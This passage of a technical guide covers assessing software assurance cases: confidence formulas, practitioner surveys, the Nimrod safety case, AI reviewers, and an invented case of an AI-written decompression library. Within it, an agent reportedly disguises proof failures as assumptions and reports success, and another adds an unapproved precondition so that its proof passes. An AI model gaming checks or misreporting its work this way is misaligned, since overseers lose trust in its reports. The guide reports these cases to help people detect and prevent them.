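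One counterexample is an argument that a system is safe because the engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method that they say avoids these problems. The assessor checks the logic and resolves the defeaters before calculating confidence. The formula depends on how the subclaims support their parent. For example, if tests and static analysis both look for unreachable code, such code goes undetected only if both miss it. The table applies the formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

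| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how their doubts overlap | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, using 89% and 95% for the later two, given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, here weighted 50, 30 and 20% | 86.5% |
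| The strongest covers everything the others do | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole problem in a different way | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard example, the product is 89.9 per cent if the list is 99.9 per cent likely to be complete, and nearly zero if the list is almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a subclaim at 5 per cent would never have passed the logical check. They call the splitting example contrived because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.

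This answers the extreme examples better than the mild ones. A subclaim at 80 per cent might pass the logical check, and averaging it with nineteen at 95 per cent gives 94 per cent, which still hides the weak subclaim. The new method can also produce odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, tests give 95 per cent confidence and static analysis gives 90, for a combined 99.5 per cent. Multiplying by 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are diverse enough reduces this to 89.5 per cent. That is less than the tests gave alone, even though similarity between the methods would not make the tests any weaker.

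Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that such calculations lead to trustworthy decisions. Worked examples can't provide that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves present the numbers as a supplement to review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. An assessor can use them this way without treating any percentage as a pass mark.

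Other researchers are trying to calculate confidence using more than one number. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This distinguishes an assessor who has seen strong evidence on both sides from one who has seen none, although both might put their confidence at 50 per cent.

### What practitioners do

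Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, in industries including cars, aviation and defence. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, twelve used defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive one.

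Several people didn't know whether the methods worked, or how they would defend a figure such as 86 per cent to a regulator. One said that two assessors might enter totally different numbers, and there would be no way to decide whom to trust. Some feared that managers would believe a number because numbers are reliable elsewhere in engineering. The methods can also take considerable work. One published method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 500 items in all would need at least 1,500 numbers.

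Only six of the 19 interviewees said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. More often, interviewees used the results to communicate with managers and others. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. Modifications over several decades had created this danger, and the aircraft's safety case should have identified it.

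BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, stopped the case from being accepted.

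The aircraft had been in service for decades, so the writers were justifying a decision that others had already made. People in that position easily fall into confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Haddon-Cave wanted future documents to be short and easy to understand, and to be called "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger.

Gaps in an argument are harder to see in a long assurance case. According to *LLMs as Judges*, reviewers who must find the argument in hundreds of pages may check the presentation instead of the reasoning. An assessor can start with the hazards marked "open" and the unsupported side-claims. In the Nimrod case, this would have exposed the problem quickly.

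Another remedy is eliminative argumentation, which starts from the claim that the system is unsafe. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for critical equipment, uses this method. One of Diemert's interviewees said that a similar exercise had revealed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed, and that about half were hard to fix.

Six people spent about four person-months on the outside review of DeepMind's case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model, and they had to supply their own definition of "severe harm". DeepMind had argued that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. As counterexamples, Barrett and colleagues cited the CrowdStrike outage and a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460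 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage far exceeded it.

DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters but had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers therefore stopped before assessing overall confidence. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company.

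### Do assurance cases improve outcomes?

There is little direct evidence, and neither the offshore accident figures nor the research that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed settles the question. In the interviews, 17 of 19 practitioners said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. But they were judging their own work, and finding problems in a case doesn't necessarily prevent accidents. Diemert and colleagues compare their own survey with five earlier ones, which had between 9 and 52 participants each and also asked practitioners about their practices and opinions.

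The evidence for particular activities within an assurance case, such as testing and proof, is better than the evidence for assurance cases themselves. An assessor therefore has no good reason to give a product extra credit merely for having a case. The credit should depend on the evidence in the case and the problems the developers fixed as a result of writing it.

### What AI reviewers add

AI models can produce doubts about a case much faster than people can judge them. In an earlier study, a model generated 171 of these doubts, called defeaters, for two real cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) measured the experts' agreement in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* using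 Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. For the cruise-control defeaters, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 ratings of the "why", slightly fewer than chance would predict.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the ratings and reported an average F1 score of 0.84. This score combines the share of a tool's findings that are correct with the share of real instances that it finds. In a simple yes-or-no task, a tool that raised no false alarms but missed 28 per cent of real instances would score 0.84. The software learned from defeaters that the experts agreed on, and these are probably the easier ones. It rates how well a defeater is explained, so a high rating doesn't show that the doubt is justified.

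*LLMs as Judges* describes tests of four language models as reviewers of whole assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to help. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These scores don't measure what share of the real problems a model found or how often it raised false ones. The researchers concluded that people still need to check the results. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

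An assessor can plant flaws in a sound case to measure how often a model catches flawed steps and how often it wrongly objects to sound ones. Suppose the rates are 80 per cent and 10 per cent. In a case with 200 steps, ten of them flawed, the model would raise 27 objections on average, 8 of them correct. About 1 per cent of the steps it accepted would be flawed, compared with 5 per cent at the start. That is useful, but the two flaws it missed could be the most serious.

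In a 2025 study for NASA, Patrick Graydon examined proposals to use language models in this way. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, he found that "defeaters" had come to mean hazards or failure conditions instead of flaws in reasoning, and that a generic search for them may not replace safety analysis. One of the Large Hadron Collider defeaters fits this description. It is the machine's complete dependence on one monitoring system, which an ordinary hazard analysis should already have revealed.

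Models can also estimate the probabilities in a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaces human experts with a panel of models, partly to make the estimates reproducible. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models may agree because they share a mistake.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good cases despite the struggle or because of it. If engineers come to understand their system by struggling with the argument, an AI that writes and reviews the case could remove much of the benefit, even if the models improve. The Personal Understanding Statements that Bloomfield later proposed would be one way to check.

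### The assessor's final statement

The assessor should reach a clear decision about a named version of the software and a stated use. To accept a case outright, the assessor must find that every necessary claim has adequate support and that any remaining doubts are negligible even when taken together.

More often the right decision is to accept the case with named residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that small doubts can add up. For example, ten warnings from a static analysis tool that only a person has checked might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. For the hospital's log-in system, the statement might read:

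> Release 4.2 is accepted for use at this hospital with up to 500 requests a second. Two doubts remain. Only human review has addressed ten static-analysis warnings, and nobody has tested recovery from a damaged database. The hospital's head of security accepts both because the warnings concern only the display of error messages and staff can restore the database from a backup. This decision needs review after any new release or unexplained log-in.

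Accepting a doubt requires a reason and a person who takes responsibility. *Defeater Cards* also recommends recording how people will monitor the doubt and what would reopen the question.

The assessor should reject the case if a necessary claim lacks support, or if an open defeater could change the decision and nobody has assessed its risk. High confidence in the other branches can't make up for this. If the hospital's developers have no evidence that requests reach the checker only through the gateway, the claim that password guesses are limited is unsupported, even if each program works correctly. The system may still be secure, so the assessor should state what is missing and what evidence would be enough.

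## A worked case for an AI-written decompression library

The hospital from the earlier examples wants to open compressed files that strangers send, such as scans from patients. An AI agent has written a C library that unpacks Deflate, the format used inside ZIP and gzip files. The library and all the figures about it are invented, but most of the doubts concern faults like those found in real projects.

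### The argument

- Top claim: The binary of release 1.0, running on the hospital's 64-bit Arm servers with any input of up to 64 MB, never touches memory outside its buffers, always stops, and restores the original data. It returns an error if the input isn't valid Deflate or would expand beyond 1 GB.
  - Subclaim 1: The formal specification is right.
    - Side-claim: The senders' compression tools follow the Deflate standard.
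    - Evidence: Two engineers reviewed the specification's 400 lines. Run as a program, it correctly unpacks 20,000 files from a popular compression tool.
    - Strongest defeater: The reviewers may have misread an unclear passage in the standard that the test files never exercise.
    - Response: Engineers added files that use all three of Deflate's block types, and an outside expert ruled on each unclear passage.
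  - Subclaim 2: The binary satisfies the specification.
    - Side-claim: The theorem's preconditions allow every input and buffer that the hospital's programs can supply.
    - Evidence: Two separately written checkers accept a Lean proof about the binary's machine code.
    - Strongest defeater: The preconditions may exclude an unusual input, such as an empty file.
    - Response: Engineers listed every call to the library and found one that could pass an empty file. They extended the theorem to cover it.
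  - Subclaim 3: The unverified parts beneath the binary are sound.
    - Side-claim: The list of these parts (the processor, the operating system and the memory allocator) is complete.
    - Evidence: The processor agreed with the proof's machine model on 100 million random instruction sequences. A week of fuzzing found no fault in the code that passes files to the library.
    - Strongest defeater: The allocator may reserve less memory than the program requests.
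    - Response: The calling program now reserves one fixed block when it starts and tests its full length.
  - Subclaim 4: Every run finishes within 30 seconds and uses at most 1.1 GB of memory.
    - Side-claim: The server is never slower than the test machine.
    - Evidence: A proof limits the number of passes through the main loop, and the slowest test file took 9 seconds.
    - Strongest defeater: A small file can expand enormously.
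    - Response: The library stops with an error when the output reaches 1 GB.
  - Subclaim 5: The shipped binary is the one that the engineers examined.
    - Side-claim: Nothing replaces the file after installation.
    - Evidence: The fingerprints match, and the build service signed a record of the build.
    - Strongest defeater: The server may load an older copy that another program installed.
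    - Response: The calling program checks the fingerprint of the copy it loads.

The output limit is necessary because Deflate can represent 258 bytes of repeated data with two bits. One byte of input can therefore expand to 1,032 bytes, and a 64 MB file to about 66 GB. The program provably stops because each pass through the main loop reads at least one bit, and 64 MB contains 512 million bits, so there can be at most 512 million passes.

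The first subclaim needs more than a proof that decompression reverses compression, because lean-zip's proof of this covered only files that lean-zip had compressed. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, proved a similar result and also wrote a formal specification because they found parts of the Deflate standard unclear. They could show their program's compatibility with other Deflate tools only by experiment.

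Test files have to cover every variant of a format. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI-written encryption routine that always packed two bits into each number, which was correct only for the smallest of the standard's settings. The routine passed every proof and the official tests for that setting. Only the tests for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

The empty-file case also has a precedent in real code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify parts of the compression library behind xz. They found that a call with no input could make the code do arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard leaves undefined. Their theorem for the main decoding function excludes that call.

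Their work is the closest real counterpart to the invented case, and it shows how much a proof of a decoder can leave out. The theorems assume that memory allocation works, and they don't establish that the functions stop or cover the code that reads the .xz container. The researchers had to rewrite some of the C before their tools could handle it, so applying the result to the original library also requires an argument that the two versions behave alike.

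### Putting numbers on the case

The assessor estimates confidence in each subclaim together with its side-claim:

| Subclaim | Confidence | Doubt | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification | 96% | 4% | Two of the team's last 50 specifications turned out to be wrong |
| 2. Binary | 99% | 1% | Reviewers may have misread a precondition |
| 3. Unverified parts | 97% | 3% | Rare processor and operating system faults are hard to find |
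| 4. Time and memory | 99% | 1% | The time limit rests partly on measurement |
| 5. Shipped binary | 99.5% | 0.5% | Somebody could compromise the build service |

All five subclaims must be true, and nobody knows how the doubts about them overlap, so the assessor adds the doubts to get 9.5 per cent. Confidence in the top claim is therefore at least 90.5 per cent. The subclaim about the specification is the weakest.

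The team can afford one more check:

| Extra check | Days of work | Doubt before and after | Percentage points gained per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the specification with three established decompressors on 10 million unusual files | 3 | 4% to 2% | 0.67 |
| Have a second team write a specification and prove that the two agree | 10 | 4% to 1.5% | 0.25 |
| Test the machine model with extreme values | 8 | 3% to 2% | 0.13 |
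| Run a third proof checker | 1 | 1% to 0.9% | 0.10 |

A second specification would raise the lower bound most, but the comparison with other decompressors would raise it most for the effort required. The estimate of 2 per cent assumes that the comparison catches half of all faulty specifications. Out of 100 specifications, four would be wrong and the comparison would catch two, leaving two wrong among the 98 that pass. The team runs the comparison and finds no disagreement, which raises the lower bound to 92.5 per cent.

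Such numbers are mainly useful for ranking options, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise, but even the ranking depends on the estimates. If the comparison caught only one faulty specification in ten, its gain per day would fall to about 0.13, and the second specification would be the better choice.

A single total also combines failures of very different severity. A garbled scan is a problem, but a memory error could let an attacker take over the server. For memory safety alone, time limits don't matter, and the assessor puts the doubt about the specification at 0.5 per cent because the property has much the same definition for every program. The remaining doubts add up to 5 per cent, so the lower bound for memory safety is 95 per cent, and the weakest subclaim is now the one about the unverified parts.

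### A rival file with three audits

Suppose another supplier offers a similar library with a file that contains only the statement "three AI audits found nothing". The file doesn't identify the version, the properties the auditors checked or the kinds of fault they can find.

The number of audits means little without evidence about what they miss. Suppose such libraries start with three faults on average, and each of three audits catches 52 per cent of them. By the earlier Poisson formula, the chance that no faults remain is 72 per cent if the audits miss faults independently, but only 24 per cent if they all miss the same ones. If the audits are three runs of one model, the chance could be close to 24 per cent.

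The rival library might still be better, but the hospital has little reason to believe so, and a critic has no particular step to examine. The audits would be more useful as part of a larger assurance case. In the hospital's case, for example, they could support the third subclaim, which covers code that has no proof.

### An agent submits a patch

A month later, an AI agent submits a patch that makes the library 20 per cent faster. Deflate replaces repeated data with instructions such as "go back 2 bytes and copy 6". If the output so far ends in "ab", that instruction adds "ababab". Release 1.0 copies one byte at a time, so it can reuse bytes it has just written. The patch copies eight bytes at a time.

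Copying eight bytes at a time creates two dangers. If the distance is less than eight, the program will read bytes that it hasn't written yet, so the agent keeps the old method for short distances. The program can also write past the end of the buffer. Copying nine bytes, for example, takes two steps that write 16 bytes in total, which can overrun the buffer by seven. The agent therefore adds a precondition that every output buffer has seven spare bytes at the end.

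Lean accepts the new proof, and the tests pass because the test program happens to use large buffers. The hospital's programs supply buffers with no spare bytes, so the patched library could overwrite their memory.

The engineers go through the evidence:

| Evidence | What happens to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Deflate specification, and its comparison with other decompressors | Survives | The specification and the definitions it uses are unchanged |
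| Proof about the binary | Rerun, with repairs if necessary | The machine code has changed |
| Review of the theorem's preconditions | A person must decide | The agent added a requirement |
| Tests of the machine model | Survive if they covered the eight-byte copying instructions | Release 1.0 may not have used those instructions |
| Fuzzing and timing tests | Rerun | They concern the old binary |
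| Fingerprint and build record | Replace | They identify the old file |

Until somebody completes this work, the second subclaim is unsupported, and so is the top claim. Reducing confidence in the top claim from 99 to 90 per cent would be a mistake, because the old proof doesn't cover the new binary.

An engineer rejects the new precondition. The agent then changes the patch to copy the last few bytes one at a time and proves the original theorem. The engineers also check that the agent hasn't filled gaps in the Lean proof with assumptions. In Philipp's project, an agent suppressed proof failures by adding the facts it couldn't prove as assumptions, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

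### When a review is still valid

A patch can change a theorem's meaning without changing its text, by changing a definition elsewhere, so comparing the text before and after is not enough. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that stores each human review with fingerprints of the theorem and the definitions its statement depends on. They tested it on 229 pairs of successive file versions from Lean's mathematics library, treating every theorem as if somebody had reviewed it. The tool marked 118 of the 12,898 reviews to be redone, and in 78 of those cases the theorem's text had not changed.

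A text comparison that also included the surrounding code missed only one of the 118, but it sent back 1,831 reviews. Fingerprints could therefore save reviewers a lot of time. They can't show that the original review was right. The results also come from mathematics, so the savings for software could differ.

Small repairs can gradually change what a project proves. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, examined a project about a controller for two water tanks, on which they had used ChatGPT to help with the proofs. The proof assistant accepted the whole project with no gaps, but 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed in substance. The main theorem was supposed to establish four requirements but now assumed three of them. Another change allowed the water to reach the top of a tank, which the original had ruled out.

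Some of the 16 changes were improvements, such as supplying a missing definition. Woodcock and colleagues now give the agent a machine-readable contract that lists the parts it may edit. A separate program rejects any other change, even if the proof assistant accepts the result. Under such a contract, the hospital's agent could not have added its precondition without asking. People still have to decide whether a permitted change is a good one.

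New features sometimes require changes to a specification, so banning all such changes would be too strict. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The old proof assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, and a new feature made this false. OpenAI's Codex agent proposed a weaker rule requiring the collector to have a record of every such pointer, and Wang accepted it after review. A later audit found that the old assumption was still in part of the specification, even though the main theorem had already been proved.

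### How much repair costs

A proof that breaks after a patch is weak evidence that the patch is wrong. Mandiga and Li reorganised short Lean programs without changing their behaviour (*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, 2026). After they moved code into a helper function, the proofs supplied with the benchmark still worked only 4 per cent of the time on average, and proofs by three specialised AI models worked between 13 and 27 per cent of the time. But many repairs were trivial. A simple edit to one name fixed 51 of the 54 supplied proofs and 58 of the 85 AI-written proofs that had failed and were eligible for that edit.

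Proofs of unchanged code can also break when the prover changes. Ochem, the chief product officer of the verification company AdaCore, found this with his seven-year-old code. He expected the repairs to take him several days, but an AI agent made them in about an hour with a few high-level hints. He then asked it to make the proofs easier to check, and the agent cut the time limit for each proof attempt from 600 seconds to 120.

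The code was in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. It already contained specifications and assertions explaining why each step was correct, and the prover showed the agent exactly which checks failed. These conditions are unusually favourable. In another account from AdaCore, an agent at first made no meaningful progress in proving that SPARK code was free of runtime errors. The code's structure was poorly suited to proof, and it used floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to reason about. A person worked with the agent on and off for a couple of weeks to prove much of it.

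Repair is therefore likely to be easiest when the original authors recorded why their code works. The hospital should keep the invariants and explanations from release 1.0 along with the finished proof. It also needs a plan for patches that the agent can't prove correct. In *ProofCoder* (2026), the best configuration of a proof-writing agent succeeded on 60 per cent of the benchmark tasks, up from 47 per cent for the previous best system. The simplest plan is to keep running the old release until the new proof is ready, unless the patch fixes a dangerous fault.

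### Keeping the case current

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product and a change process that people manage. If agents submit patches every day, engineers can't reread the whole case each time.

Researchers have proposed "dynamic" safety cases that change with the system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) suggests sorting claims after each change into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim already carries an estimate of how much it would cost to replace its evidence. Engineers use that cost and the danger involved to decide what to redo first, and whether to use proof, simulation or human review. So far the researchers have built only the part that handles design-stage evidence, and have demonstrated it on an example of a robot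 that inspects nuclear stores.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching each piece of evidence to the fingerprint of the file it concerns and having software block any release that lacks the required evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dating evidence and keeping a tested way to return to the previous version. Both papers were written for systems that contain AI models, but the same methods would work for the hospital's library. A release gate would have stopped the patch from shipping with the old proof, but to stop the new proof with the extra precondition, it would also have had to compare the theorem with the approved one.

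Operating records can be used to update a case between patches. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to adjust confidence in individual claims as evidence arrives from the running system. For the hospital's library, decompressing a million files successfully would add little confidence in its security, but one confirmed write outside a buffer would refute the top claim.

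### The assessor's decision

The engineers rerun the proof, the fuzzing and the timing tests on release 1.1, which contains the corrected patch. They also extend the tests of the machine model to cover the new copying instructions. The assessor's estimates return to their earlier values, with lower bounds of 92.5 per cent for the top claim and 95 per cent for memory safety.

The assessor considers this too low for a program that runs next to patient records. Isolating the library in its own process would help, but the barrier would depend on the same operating system and processor that account for most of the doubt about memory safety. The assessor therefore accepts release 1.1 on these conditions:

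- The library runs on a separate server that holds no patient records and can send only unpacked files to the rest of the network.
- The receiving programs treat those files as untrusted, since a correctly unpacked file can still contain an attack.
- The hospital's head of security accepts the remaining doubts about the specification and the unverified parts in writing.
- Agents may change the code and its proof, but a named engineer must approve any change to the specification, the preconditions or the machine model.
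- A new binary, processor or operating system version needs a fresh check of the evidence it affects before use.
- The hospital stops using the library after any unexplained crash, timeout or wrong output, until engineers have found the cause and the assessor has reviewed the case again.
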